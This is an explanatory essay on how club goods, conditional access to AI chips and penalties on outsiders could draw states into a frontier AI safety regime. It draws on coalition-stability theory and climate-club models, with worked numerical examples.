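# Membership incentives for a frontier AI governance regime: club goods, conditional access and penalties on outsiders

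## The idea of a club for frontier AI safety

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a state could import the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips only if it regulated the companies that develop AI on its territory and let inspectors check that it did so. A new International AI Agency would set the safety rules and monitor compliance, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. The states that make the chips would sell large quantities only to countries that the agency had found compliant. A country that failed could try again once it had fixed its rules.

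O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, had already sketched a similar but broader bargain. Members would regulate their own AI developers, share the gains from AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and deny chips and cloud computing to non-members that might undercut them. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to AI hardware and software. O'Keefe treats the shared gains partly as compensation for the burden of regulating.

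Both proposals assume that states will accept safety obligations on AI if membership brings them something outsiders cannot get. Economists have modelled the same idea for climate agreements, and the nuclear nonproliferation treaty is a similar bargain. If advanced AI could cause a disaster, a state already has reason to make its own AI safe, but a reward is still necessary because most of the benefit goes to other people.

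### Safety as a public good

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from it. National defence is the usual example, because an army that protects one household in a district also protects the neighbours, including those who pay no tax.

AI safety has much of this character. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that the use of AI products, and the effects of accidents and misuse, cross borders. A model that helps someone design a toxic chemical or write malware endangers countries that had no say in its development. A state that makes its developers test their models therefore protects foreigners who contributed nothing to the tests, but it stays exposed to careless developers abroad, however strict its own rules are. For this reason, scientists meeting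 in Venice issued a statement, quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, asking the world to recognise AI safety as a global public good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, treat whether it is one as an open question, and compare AI with climate change, nuclear safety and global health.

Public goods invite free-riding, in which a state benefits from the safety that others pay for and pays nothing itself. Suppose there are ten states, and each can run a safety programme that costs it 3 and prevents damage worth 1 to every state, including itself. Each programme brings the world a benefit of 10 for a cost of 3, but leaves the state that runs it 2 worse off. If all ten states run programmes, each ends up with 10 − 3 = 7. A state that drops out while the other nine continue pays nothing and still gets 9. Every state has this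 same incentive to drop out, and if they all act on it, there are no programmes.

In the same example, a benefit worth more than 2, open only to states that run the programme, reverses the choice, which is all a membership incentive has to do in the simplest case. The real numbers are much harder to estimate, partly because states have reason to disguise them. Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, recalls the economist Paul Samuelson's 1954 warning that each person gains by pretending to care less about a shared good than they do. Similarly, a government that is privately worried about AI accidents may understate its concern in negotiations and hope that others will do the work.

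A state outside the regime might gain business as well as free safety. Belfield worries about "compute havens", countries that would attract AI developers with lax rules as tax havens attract money. Members would then lose both business and protection. States that join can also let the others down. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) lists cheating and cutting corners as temptations separate from free-riding. Cheating includes secretly exceeding an agreed limit on computing resources, and cutting corners means weakening safeguards to develop faster. A club therefore has to make sure its members comply, as well as persuade states to join.

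### What a club good is

The theory of clubs starts with James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965). Economists at the time had a theory of purely private goods, which one person uses up, and the beginnings of a theory of purely public goods. Buchanan thought that few goods were purely public and that the interesting cases lay between the two. His example was a swimming pool, which may be too expensive for one family. Forty families can share one happily, but four hundred cannot.

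Two properties matter here. *Excludability* means that the owners can keep out people who do not pay, at a tolerable cost. *Rivalry* means that one person's use leaves less for others. A sandwich is fully rival, while a swimming pool is only partly rival because swimmers do not get in each other's way until it is crowded. The Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) makes the same point with roads, libraries and parks, which behave like public goods only until they become crowded.

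Buchanan's formal step was to put the number of sharers into the account of what a person wants. In his notation a person's utility depends on pairs (X, N), where X is the amount of a good available to the group and N is the number of people who share it. The cost to each person depends on the same pairs. Two conditions then have to hold together:

- the benefit to a member of a slightly larger pool equals what the enlargement costs that member;
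- the benefit to a member of one more person in the club equals what that person adds to the member's costs. Both quantities are normally negative, since a newcomer brings crowding and also lowers everyone's dues.

If a pool of fixed size costs 8,000 a year, split equally among n members, and each member values it at 1,000 − 5n, then each gains 1,000 − 5n − 8,000/n. That gain is 500 with 20 members, 600 with 40 and 500 again with 80. The club should stop at 40, because the next member would reduce the pool's value to each existing member, through crowding, by slightly more than it would reduce their dues.

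A club works only if it can exclude non-members. Buchanan argued that people will hesitate to share the cost of a swimming pool if they expect to swim without paying. He also thought that exclusion depended on law as much as on physical barriers, so that with suitable property rights a club could exclude non-members from almost any good. Later usage varies on whether club goods are rival, meaning that one member's use leaves less for others. Marciano defines them as non-rival, although crowding is central to Buchanan's own example. Exclusion is the essential property for an AI regime, and "club good" here means a good that members share and can deny to non-members. Rivalry still affects how many members the suppliers can serve, because a chip installed in one country is not available to another, and Belfield notes that the best chips are scarce.

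An AI safety club would differ from a swimming club, whose members' dues pay for the pool. In the Secure Chips Agreement, the chips come from an existing industry, and states contribute through their conduct, which makes members and outsiders alike safer. The agreement therefore uses access to chips, which can be denied to outsiders, to encourage states to provide safety, which cannot. Buchanan's club stops admitting people once crowding outweighs the saving from sharing costs, whereas a safety club always has a reason to admit more states, because each one outside is a possible source of accidents.

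Club goods are distinct from three other things that states offer or threaten. One is the *side payment*, a transfer to a particular state in return for its agreement. Cash is the clearest example, because money given to one state can't also be given to another. O'Keefe's list of possible benefits includes both side payments (cash) and club goods (subsidised access to AI models, which many members could use at once).

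A *sanction* penalises a state for its behaviour. A club may impose sanctions on states that don't join, such as a tariff or a ban on unrelated trade. These are penalties on outsiders, as distinct from punishments for members that cheat. Whether a measure is a penalty or a withheld benefit depends on what the state had before. Belfield expects that large chip importers without effective AI regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, could resent the Secure Chips Agreement because it might limit purchases they already make. When he wrote in 2024, US export controls were meant to cut China off from advanced chips, so the same agreement would give China a way to regain access.

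An *alliance benefit* goes to a state because it is an ally. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute in Washington, describes a "strategy of control" that would confine leading AI technology to a small club of US allies. Such a club gives states an incentive to follow safety rules only if allies can lose their membership by neglecting the rules and other states can earn membership by keeping them. O'Keefe's proposal leans towards this conditional model, with the United States and its democratic allies at the core and membership open to most states that accept the terms.

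### What the club would trade in

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that qualifies one year may be ordinary two years later. Regulators need something they can measure before a model exists, so several governments have used the amount of computation used in training as a proxy for capability. In 2024 Belfield described 10²⁶ operations as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny, about five times his figure for GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. Governments would raise the threshold over time so that it covered only a few systems. The proxy is rough, and better algorithms can make it less accurate.

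*Compute* is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Emery-Xu and colleagues count it as one of three main inputs to AI, with algorithms and data. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and steal, but compute requires hardware that has to be manufactured and shipped, which is why so many proposals focus on it. Belfield cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than three in every million chips of all kinds. These chips also become outdated quickly, so a country that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying them.

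*Model weights* are the numbers a model acquires in training, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the parameters that encode its core intelligence. They are stored as a computer file, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help or permission. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Others guard them because a thief would get the product of the whole training effort.

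*Remote model access* lets people use a model without holding its weights. The model runs on the supplier's machines, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet through an application programming interface (API). Emery-Xu and colleagues note the argument for this arrangement as a way to keep advanced AI at a distance from malicious users and rival states. The supplier can also cut off access later, which makes it a revocable benefit, unlike a chip already delivered.

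In return, a state would take on *safety obligations*. In Belfield's version, these begin with domestic law requiring developers to notify the government before a large training run and assess its risks, protect their weights against theft, report how they use their biggest data centres, and submit new models to independent tests before release. Some of these requirements went beyond what companies were doing when he wrote. No developer had then reached the third of five steps on a security scale from the research organisation RAND, where a developer could probably stop a criminal syndicate. The obligations would also have an international part. In O'Keefe's proposal, an intergovernmental body would set common standards, each state would write them into its own rules, and the body's experts and other members would check the result.

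A state that joins the club has to pay its regulators. Its companies may also release products later than competitors elsewhere, and foreigners will inspect facilities that it regards as sensitive. Belfield writes that in the 1990s the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets.

### The argument in six premises

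In 2023, Ho and colleagues suggested that access to frontier AI could draw states into a governance regime, but called the idea speculative. The full case for a club depends on six claims.

1. **Suppliers can withhold the benefits from outsiders.** The fence has to hold against smuggling, theft and rival sellers, and cost the suppliers no more than they are willing to bear.
2. **The benefits, with any penalty on outsiders, are worth more to a state than its obligations cost.** The comparison is with the best the state could do outside, where it still enjoys whatever safety the members produce.
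3. **Granting the benefits does not create the danger that the regime exists to prevent.** O'Keefe warns that a state might collect chips or model weights as a member and then leave with them.
4. **The promises of suppliers and members are credible.** Members have to believe that supply will continue while they comply, and suppliers have to believe that members will comply when nobody is watching.
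5. **Penalties push outsiders to join more than to build alternatives.** Belfield names smuggling, algorithms that need less compute, and a home-grown chip industry as the alternatives that a chip regime encourages.
6. **The states whose conduct matters most are among those that the incentives can move.** These include the states that would found the club and supply its benefits, and also China, which Belfield thought likely to stay outside an international AI agency composed of US allies.

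## When joining pays: the theory of stable coalitions

Whether a state gains by joining the club depends partly on who else has joined. A bigger club makes the world safer for everyone, including states outside it, which gives them a reason not to join. But a bigger club can also offer its members more and do more harm to outsiders. Economists have a theory of which groups hold together under these conditions. They developed it for cartels and then applied it to environmental treaties, with mostly discouraging results.

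### Internal and external stability

d’Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, studied an industry of identical firms, some of which form a cartel. The members hold back production to raise the price. The other firms sell at the same high price without holding anything back, so an outsider always earns more than a member. They quote the economist George Stigler, who had observed in 1950 that the promoter of a merger gets from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

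This seems to doom every cartel. But a member that is thinking of leaving should not compare its profit with what outsiders earn today, because its own departure would shrink the cartel and lower the price. It should compare its profit with what an outsider would earn afterwards. Let M(k) be what each member gets when the group has k members, and O(k) what each outsider gets. A group of k is then

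- *internally stable* if M(k) ≥ O(k − 1), so that no member gains by leaving;
- *externally stable* if O(k) ≥ M(k + 1), so that no outsider gains by joining.

A coalition is stable when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that a finite industry of identical firms always has at least one stable cartel. Their proof starts with a cartel of one and adds firms one at a time for as long as joining pays. The process must stop because the number of firms is finite. At that size, no outsider wants to join, and since the last firm gained by joining and all the firms are identical, no member wants to leave. The stable cartel can be very small, however. In their worked example, the only stable size is three, whether the industry has four firms or four thousand.

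### Why self-enforcing treaties tend to be small

No court can make a state stay in a treaty or accept a punishment. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore looked for agreements that states would keep out of self-interest alone. In both of his models, a treaty did little good when many countries shared the resource.

The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, published a worked version of the simpler model. Ten identical countries share a polluted resource. Each country's benefit is w times the total clean-up by all ten, and its cost is cq²/2, where q is its own clean-up. A country acting alone cleans up until the cost of the next unit equals its own benefit from that unit, so q = w/c. With w = 10 and c = 0.25, that is 40 units. Treaty members maximise their joint benefit, so each of k members counts the gains to all k and cleans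 up k times as much.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | World total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A country in a treaty with four members gets 5,600 if it stays and 6,200 if it leaves, so it leaves. In a treaty with three members, it gets 4,600 either way, so it has no reason to leave. Three is therefore the largest number of members a stable treaty can have, and such a treaty achieves only about 12 per cent of the gain from full cooperation.

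The treaty does punish departures, but mildly. When one of four members leaves, the other three reduce their clean-up from 160 units each to 120, because they now count the benefit to three countries instead of four. The threat is credible because doing less is then in their own interest, but it is also weak. In a large group, one departure barely changes how much the rest clean up, so the country that leaves loses very little.

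The number three depends on the shape of the cost and benefit curves. The FAO reports that other curves produce stable treaties of every size, from no members to all countries. But large treaties appear only where the countries would have done almost as well without one.

Barrett's other model repeats the game indefinitely, which allows harsher threats. With the ten-country numbers above, a country that cheats on full cooperation gains 16,200 in the first round. If the others respond by giving up cooperation for good, the cheat loses 16,200 in every later round. That would deter any country that values the next round's payoff at least half as much as the current one's. But carrying out the threat would hurt the others just as much as the cheat, and they would all rather return to cooperation, so a country that foresees this has no reason to fear the threat.

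Barrett therefore allowed only punishments that the other countries would actually carry out, which limits how many can cooperate. For one set of curves, the FAO puts the limit for full cooperation at 67 countries. Cheaper clean-up raises the limit to 102 but cuts the gain from cooperating by more than half, because countries would do more of the clean-up without a treaty. Barrett later found in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) that the limit varies enormously with the problem, since three countries are too many for some problems and 200 is a small number for others.

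It is unclear how far this pessimism applies to AI. The models predict the worst outcomes for problems that many similar countries share, whereas few states are home to frontier AI developers. The FAO concludes that a treaty among a few countries can be stable and achieve a good deal. The treaties in these models also have neither a club good nor a penalty on outsiders, such as the tariff that the economist William Nordhaus added to a climate policy model.

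### Ten states and a threshold

Suppose again that there are ten identical states, but now with a club and different invented numbers. Each member's safety programme costs that member 5 and is worth 2 to every state, including the member.

No state joins without a reward, because joining leaves it 3 worse off whatever the others do. But if all ten joined, each would get 10 × 2 − 5 = 15.

Now suppose that the club gives its members a benefit that outsiders can't get, and perhaps penalises outsiders as well. Together the benefit and the penalty are worth 0.6 to a state for every other member, since a bigger club has more to sell and a bigger market to close. A state that finds k others already in the club will join if

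2 + 0.6k ≥ 5,

which means that k must be at least 5, if a state that is indifferent joins. A club of five falls apart, because each member has only four partners, and 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 does not cover the shortfall of 3. A club of six grows. The next state to consider it finds six members, so the incentive is worth 3.6 and joining pays. Each later state has a stronger reason to join than the one before. The only stable sizes are zero and ten.

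In Barrett's model, the temptation to stay out grows as the treaty gains members. In this example it stays at 3 while the incentive to join grows, so the club either collapses or takes in everyone. This result holds only if the incentive grows with membership, and a rival supplier that sold the same goods to outsiders would weaken that incentive.

The threshold is the same whether the 0.6 is a benefit or a penalty, but the states' payoffs differ. If it is all benefit, each of the ten members gets 15 + 5.4 = 20.4, and a state that left would get 18, the value of the other nine programmes. If it is all penalty, a member gets 15 and a state that left would get 18 − 5.4 = 12.6. In both cases a state gets 2.4 more by staying than by leaving, which satisfies the *participation condition* that a state be at least as well off inside as outside. The example also assumes that the benefit and the penalty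 cost the members nothing, whereas states that impose export bans and tariffs usually lose trade.

### Minimum-participation clauses

Since a club with no members is also stable, the incentives alone do not start one. The first few states to join would be worse off, so each can reasonably wait for others to go first. Negotiators often address this with a *minimum-participation clause*, under which a treaty binds nobody until a set number of states have ratified it. With a threshold of six, a state in the example could ratify early without risk, because it would owe nothing if fewer than six ratified. Once six had ratified, the remaining four would want to join.

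According to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), almost all international environmental treaties contain a minimum participation clause, but little is known about how well these clauses promote cooperation.

In theory, a minimum participation clause can help even without a membership benefit. Suppose the 0.6 is removed and the threshold is six. If exactly six states sign, each gets 6 × 2 − 5 = 7. If one of them withdraws, the treaty lapses and that state gets nothing, so all six stay. The other four contribute nothing and get 12 each. In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) found similarly that the clause can hold together a group smaller than the whole when the states choose the threshold themselves. In an earlier working paper (2003), they used this to explain why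 all countries often agree on such a rule even though some do not intend to sign. In the example, the four outsiders have reason to vote for the rule because they benefit when the other six contribute.

If the threshold were set at ten, each state would have to choose between 15 and nothing, and all would sign. But any single government could then block the treaty, through stubbornness or domestic politics. The threat to abandon the treaty if one state stays out is also hard to believe. The remaining nine could carry on and get 13 each, so they would be tempted to rewrite the clause, and the tenth state would know it. The same weakness undermines the harsh threats in Barrett's repeated game.

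The best-known case is the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, whose emission limits became binding only after a substantial number of countries had ratified. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, judges that this had little effect on what countries did. Such a clause protects early joiners from being left alone, but it gives a state no reason to want the obligations. In an AI club, the membership benefit would have to provide that reason.

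### Members that cheat

So far every member has done its work. Suppose instead that a member can secretly skip its safety programme, that inspectors catch it with probability q, and that the club then treats it as an outsider. In the full club of ten, a cheat saves 5, forgoes the 2 that its own programme would have been worth to it, and risks losing the 5.4 that comes with membership. It will comply only if

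2 + 5.4q ≥ 5,

so q has to be at least 3/5.4, or about 0.56. This is the *compliance condition*, that a member be at least as well off keeping the rules as breaking them secretly.

Suppose that q is only 0.3 and the 5.4 is entirely a membership benefit. A state then gets 18 by staying out and 20.4 by joining honestly, so the participation condition holds. But it gets 18 + 0.7 × 5.4, or about 21.8, by joining and cheating. Every state faces the same payoffs, so all ten join and none runs a safety programme.

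The two conditions coincide only when inspectors catch all cheating. Otherwise the compliance condition is harder to meet, especially in a small club. In a club of eight, the benefit at stake is 7 × 0.6 = 4.2, so q has to be at least about 0.71. In a club of six, the benefit is only 3, so even certain detection leaves a member indifferent between complying and cheating. A new club, while it is still small, therefore needs better inspectors than an established one, but it will probably have less capable ones.

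Kyoto failed on both participation and compliance, according to Barrett. The United States did not join. Canada joined and agreed to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were about 30 per cent above that target. Barrett adds that a treaty must also require something substantial. Nearly every country belonged to the earlier framework convention on climate change, and compliance was perfect because it did not require anyone to cut emissions. An AI agreement could likewise reach ten members and full compliance by setting rules that developers already follow.

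What would q be for AI? Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the nuclear inspections usually cited as a model apply largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted anything so intrusive. They think military uses of AI will be even harder to inspect, especially in cyber operations. A cyber weapon loses most of its value once somebody else knows about it, whereas counting stored explosives doesn't make them less useful.

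### Heavier fines and mistaken inspectors

If inspectors catch few cheats, the club could impose heavier penalties on those it catches. With q = 0.3, a total loss of 10 would deter cheating where a loss of 5.4 would not. But inspectors may also misread a data-centre log or mistake a permitted training run for a forbidden one, so a state that expects to keep the rules has to allow for being punished anyway.

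Let r be the probability that inspectors wrongly find an honest member guilty, and let P be everything a state loses when the club punishes it, including the lost benefit. In the full club,

- honest behaviour beats cheating only if (q − r)P ≥ 3;
- honest membership beats staying out only if rP ≤ 2.4.

The compliance condition therefore sets a minimum punishment and the participation condition sets a maximum. If inspectors catch 40 per cent of cheats and wrongly accuse 10 per cent of honest members, P has to lie between 10 and 24. If they wrongly accuse 20 per cent instead, P has to be at least 15 to deter cheats and at most 12 to keep honest states in, so no punishment meets both conditions. Better inspection makes both conditions easier to meet, whereas a heavier punishment deters cheats but also gives honest states more reason to leave.

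An informal model that appeared online in 2026 applies the same trade-off to a single AI developer, rather than a state, deciding whether to join a regulatory scheme. The developer can join and follow the rules, join and secretly break them, or stay out. In the model's invented baseline, a cheat has a 50 per cent chance of being sanctioned and an honest developer has a 6 per cent chance. For the scheme to work, the fine then has to be between about 1.0 and 4.7, on a scale where the burden of following the rules is 0.2 and the value of membership is 0.48. Halving the chance of catching a cheat makes cheating the best choice. Halving the share of frontier AI capacity inside the scheme makes staying out the best choice, because the model assumes that membership is worth more when the scheme covers more of the industry. These results illustrate the trade-off but are not estimates of real values.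 The developer also makes only one decision and cannot react to what its rivals do.

Another problem is that a state can leave a treaty to escape punishment, while a regulated company can't easily leave its country's jurisdiction to escape a fine. In the example, a state facing a punishment of 10 could withdraw and lose only the 5.4. The club could collect more only if it already held something of the state's, such as a deposit.

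Kyoto's penalty was even weaker. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but, as Barrett notes, the country had to consent to its limit for that period. It could ask for a generous limit to cancel out the penalty, or fail to comply again. Barrett also warns that members who expect real penalties may weaken the obligations to avoid ever facing those penalties. An AI club with strong enforcement might then end up with weak safety rules.

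### What the example leaves out

Real states, unlike the ten in the example, are not identical. A state whose obligations cost 8 would stay out even with nine members inside, because its benefits would total only 2 + 5.4 = 7.4, and the states that lead in AI may well have unusually high costs. The other nine would still have reason to stay. States also differ in the benefits they supply. If one founding state provided the whole 5.4 because it made all the chips, the threshold would disappear, since each outsider would gain 2.4 by joining, however many others had joined. The club would then depend entirely on that supplier. Differences between states can also make it easier to see how an agreement begins, as the FAO observes, because countries that gain more from joining have reason to go first. But the same differences can produce several possible outcomes, and the theory does not always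 predict which one to expect.

The example also assumes that everyone knows what a safety programme is worth. Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, and one that thinks the danger is small will value the programmes less. Incentives can partly make up for this. A government that thought the programmes were worthless would still join nine other members, because 5.4 is more than 5, but it would not join a club of eight.

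In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model two AI developers racing for a large prize. A developer that skips safety precautions saves money and moves faster, but may lose everything in a disaster. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, whether regulation helps depends on the chance of disaster. When that chance is below one in three, the developers as a group do better by skipping precautions. When it is above about 78 per cent, they take precautions out of self-interest. Regulation is useful only between these two levels, where precautions would be better for the group but the developers tend to skip them.

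Because nobody knows the risk in advance, Han and colleagues propose letting developers choose whether to pledge precautions and punishing only those who break a pledge. In their simulations, this produced more safety than general punishment where safety was needed, and did less damage where it was not. This is an argument against penalties on outsiders, but its application to AI safety is limited. A disaster in the model destroys only the gains of the developer that took the risk, whereas the case for a club rests on harm that crosses borders.

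Perhaps the most serious omission is racing. A state that drops out of the ten-state club saves only the cost of its programme, whereas leaving a real agreement might also give it a lead in a technology that it thinks will decide who is the stronger power. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, model two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all economically relevant mental work. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that ruins both states. Whether the states pause or race depends on how far one is ahead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how sure they are that superintelligence can be built, and how bad they think a loss of control would be.

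If both states think catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause without any reward. If they fear losing the race more, both race. In between, there are conditions under which a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, much like the coalition sizes zero and ten. There are also conditions under which the leader pauses and the laggard races because the laggard sees a chance to overtake. The paper by Roussel and colleagues had not yet been peer reviewed, and its model leaves out whether either state could check on the other. Even so, it suggests that the role of membership benefits would differ greatly between these cases. Two states that both fear catastrophe enough need no benefit. Two states that would pause if they trusted each other need inspection more than rewards. A laggard with a chance of winning would need a benefit worth more than that chance.

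*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which also treats the race as one between two states or blocs, argues that an agreement's stability depends on how much defecting first improves a party's chance of winning. On this view, an agreement that only verifies what states do may be fragile, because a state could keep the rules for years and then suddenly break them. In the ten-state example, the prospect of winning could easily outweigh the membership benefit. If cheating gave a state a one-in-ten chance of a prize worth 100, its expected gain from cheating would rise by 10. The state would then comply only if 2 + 5.4q were at least 15, but that sum cannot exceed 7.4 even if inspectors catch every cheat.

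## Climate clubs: the models and the record

The 0.6 in the ten-state example was invented. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) used estimates of what the major economies gain from trade, lose to climate change and would pay to cut their emissions to work out how large a real incentive would have to be. It proposed a club whose members put a high price on carbon and charge a small tariff on imports from non-members. Other economists have since dropped the paper's more convenient assumptions, and governments have tried arrangements that resemble parts of the club.

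### A carbon price and a tariff

Nordhaus divides the world into 15 regions, including the United States, the European Union, China and India. Each region does whatever gives it the highest national income and ignores harm to foreigners. Nordhaus tries four values, from $12.50 to $100, for the *social cost of carbon*, which is the harm that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does to the whole world. Each region bears a share of that harm in proportion to its economy, so a region acting alone charges its polluters only for its own share. In a simplified version of the model, this leaves the average carbon price at about 12 per cent of the efficient level.

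The club then works as follows.

1. It sets a target carbon price equal to the global social cost of carbon. Each member has to make emitting a tonne cost at least that much at home, through a tax or a permit market.
2. Members charge a uniform tariff, between 0 and 10 per cent, on everything they import from non-members. They charge each other nothing extra, and outsiders do not retaliate.
3. Each region compares its income inside the club with its income outside.
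4. A computer looks for a stable club. It starts with some set of members, picks a group of regions at random and switches them in or out. If every region in the group gains, the new club replaces the old one. The search ends when no group wants to switch, or when the same clubs keep coming round again.

This stability test is stricter than the one in the previous section, where states move one at a time. It also removes the problem of starting a club. An empty club was stable in the ten-state example, but it would fail Nordhaus's test because all ten states would gain by joining together. Nordhaus admits, however, that he has no clear answer to how a club would begin.

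His example of the United States shows how a tariff creates the incentive to join. Suppose the target price is $25, the other rich countries have joined, and there is no tariff. Joining would cost the United States $11.9 billion a year in emission cuts and save it $10.7 billion in climate damage, a net loss of $1.2 billion. Staying out would cost only $0.3 billion and still save $7.3 billion, so the country would be $8.2 billion better off outside. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would lose $15.6 billion in trade if it stayed out, and gain $36.7 billion from taxing imports from the remaining outsiders if it joined. Joining would then leave it $44.1 billion better off than staying out.

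About 70 per cent of that swing is the gain from imposing tariffs on others, and the other 30 per cent is the loss from facing them. A large importer that taxes foreign goods buys fewer of them, which lowers the price foreigners can charge. If the tariff is low enough, this saving exceeds the harm the tariff does to the importer's own economy. Members therefore gain from imposing the penalty, but the gain shrinks as outsiders join and disappears when none are left.

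Nordhaus ran 44 combinations of price and tariff. These are some of the results.

| Target price per tonne | Tariff | Members, out of 15 regions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | 2.9 on average, unstable |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | 3.9 on average, unstable |

In Nordhaus's model, no region joins without a tariff. Even when he started with the rich countries that had taken on emission limits under the Kyoto Protocol, the group dissolved every time. With a tariff, almost every region joins at a modest carbon price. At a price of $100, few regions join until the tariff is close to its maximum, and never all of them.

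The club fails at $100 because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the target price, while the tariff that a region avoids by joining stays the same. If every region joined, emissions would fall by 18 per cent at $25 and by 72 per cent at $100. In Nordhaus's basic equations, the cost rises with the square of the cut, so the $100 target costs sixteen times as much as the $25 target. With medium tariffs, the average world carbon price is lower under a $100 target than under a $50 target, because so many regions prefer to pay the tariff.

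Nordhaus's later model, in *Dynamic climate clubs* (2021), covers many periods instead of one. He found that a club with tariffs could support deep emissions cuts if clean technology also improved quickly. Tariffs could not offset the cost of the cuts without better technology, and countries left even cheap cuts to others when there were no tariffs.

### Who starts the club

*The Club Approach* (Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues, 2017) simulates how a club could grow from a few founders, a question that Nordhaus left open. The simulation has 141 actors, with the EU counted as one, and members must spend 1 per cent of their national income on cutting emissions. The founders are "enthusiastic" countries, which join without any promise that others will follow but leave if the club makes them worse off than having no club. Every other country joins only if membership makes it better off.

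The club can attract non-members in two ways. One is a club good, preferential access to members' markets, which becomes more valuable as the combined size of the members' economies grows. The other is a *conditional commitment*, a promise by existing members to cut emissions further if a particular country joins. The table shows the share of world emissions that the final club covers. The first figure in each cell is for the club good alone, and the second is for the club good plus conditional commitments.

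| Founders | No club good | Small | Medium | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 76 | 0 / 100 |
| United States | 0 / 0 | 41 / 47 | 47 / 77 | 100 / 100 |
| EU | 0 / 0 | 36 / 50 | 61 / 79 | 100 / 100 |
| United States and EU | 0 / 50 | 50 / 56 | 61 / 79 | 100 / 100 |
| 30 most vulnerable countries | 0 / 30 | 30 / 44 | 30 / 80 | 30 / 100 |

The small club good would add about 0.3 per cent to the income of the United States and the EU if they were the only members, roughly what economists expected from a trade agreement between them. The large club good is two and a half times as valuable, which Hovi and colleagues regard as very optimistic. At the more plausible levels, a club good alone attracts a few big emitters, and then the club stops growing. Conditional commitments add many more members, but the simulation assumes that everyone believes the commitments.

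Who founds the club matters as much as how large the benefit is. The 30 most vulnerable countries have the strongest reason to want a club, but their economies are so small that when they found the club, even the large club good attracts only China. China, whose economy was about half the size of America's in the 2013 data, cannot hold a club together with a club good alone. When Hovi and colleagues added the political downside of joining a club with an adversary to their model, deals between the major emitters fared worse, mainly because China had been in military disputes with the United States and India.

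Nordhaus rules out paying countries to join because he thinks side payments make any agreement unstable. If three regions split a gain of 300 equally, two of them can propose 110 each for themselves and 80 for the third, and any new split can be undone in the same way. Dutta and Mateen (2025), using a different model, find that payments can enlarge the club. Without payments, it has at most three members. If members can pay non-members, it grows to half of all countries, and if non-members can pay too, every country may join.

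### Outsiders that hit back

Nordhaus assumes that countries would amend trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation. *Boon or Bane?* (Hagen and Schneider, 2017) points out that China had already threatened a trade war over a milder measure, a border tax on carbon. The paper compares clubs with no tariffs, tariffs by members only, and tariffs by both sides. It finds that when outsiders retaliate, tariffs strengthen clubs above a certain size but weaken smaller ones.

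For example, suppose there are ten equal states and a tariff war costs each side 0.4. In a club of four, each member fights six outsiders and loses 2.4. If it left, it would fight only the three remaining members and lose 1.2, so the tariffs give it a reason to leave. In a club of eight, each member fights two outsiders and loses 0.8, but if it left, it would fight seven members and lose 2.8. The tariffs give members a reason to stay only if the club contains more than half of the states.

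In Hagen and Schneider's model, having no club is always stable when outsiders retaliate. In most scenarios of their detailed model of world trade, the smallest club that could survive a tariff war was much larger than the club that would have been stable without tariffs. In a summary of the version published in 2021, they add that a club's sanctions work only if it includes both the EU and the United States, and that even a successful expansion can cause substantial losses by disrupting trade.

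These results imply that a club should grow by other means first and threaten outsiders later. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) suggests asking less of outsiders instead. A small first tier sets its own carbon price and requires everyone else to charge a fixed fraction of it or face tariffs. The first tier keeps that fraction just low enough that outsiders prefer complying to starting a trade war. Its members also have more reason to raise their own price, because each increase raises the price required of outsiders.

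In Iverson's main case, the United States and the EU form the first tier, and the other countries have to match 43 per cent of its price. This tiered club achieves 32 per cent of the efficient cut in global emissions. A conventional club of the same two members would achieve 9 per cent if nobody else joined, and countries acting independently would achieve 7 per cent. If the United States and the EU do not cooperate with each other, perhaps because one of them is too big to punish, the tiered club's figure falls to 16 per cent.

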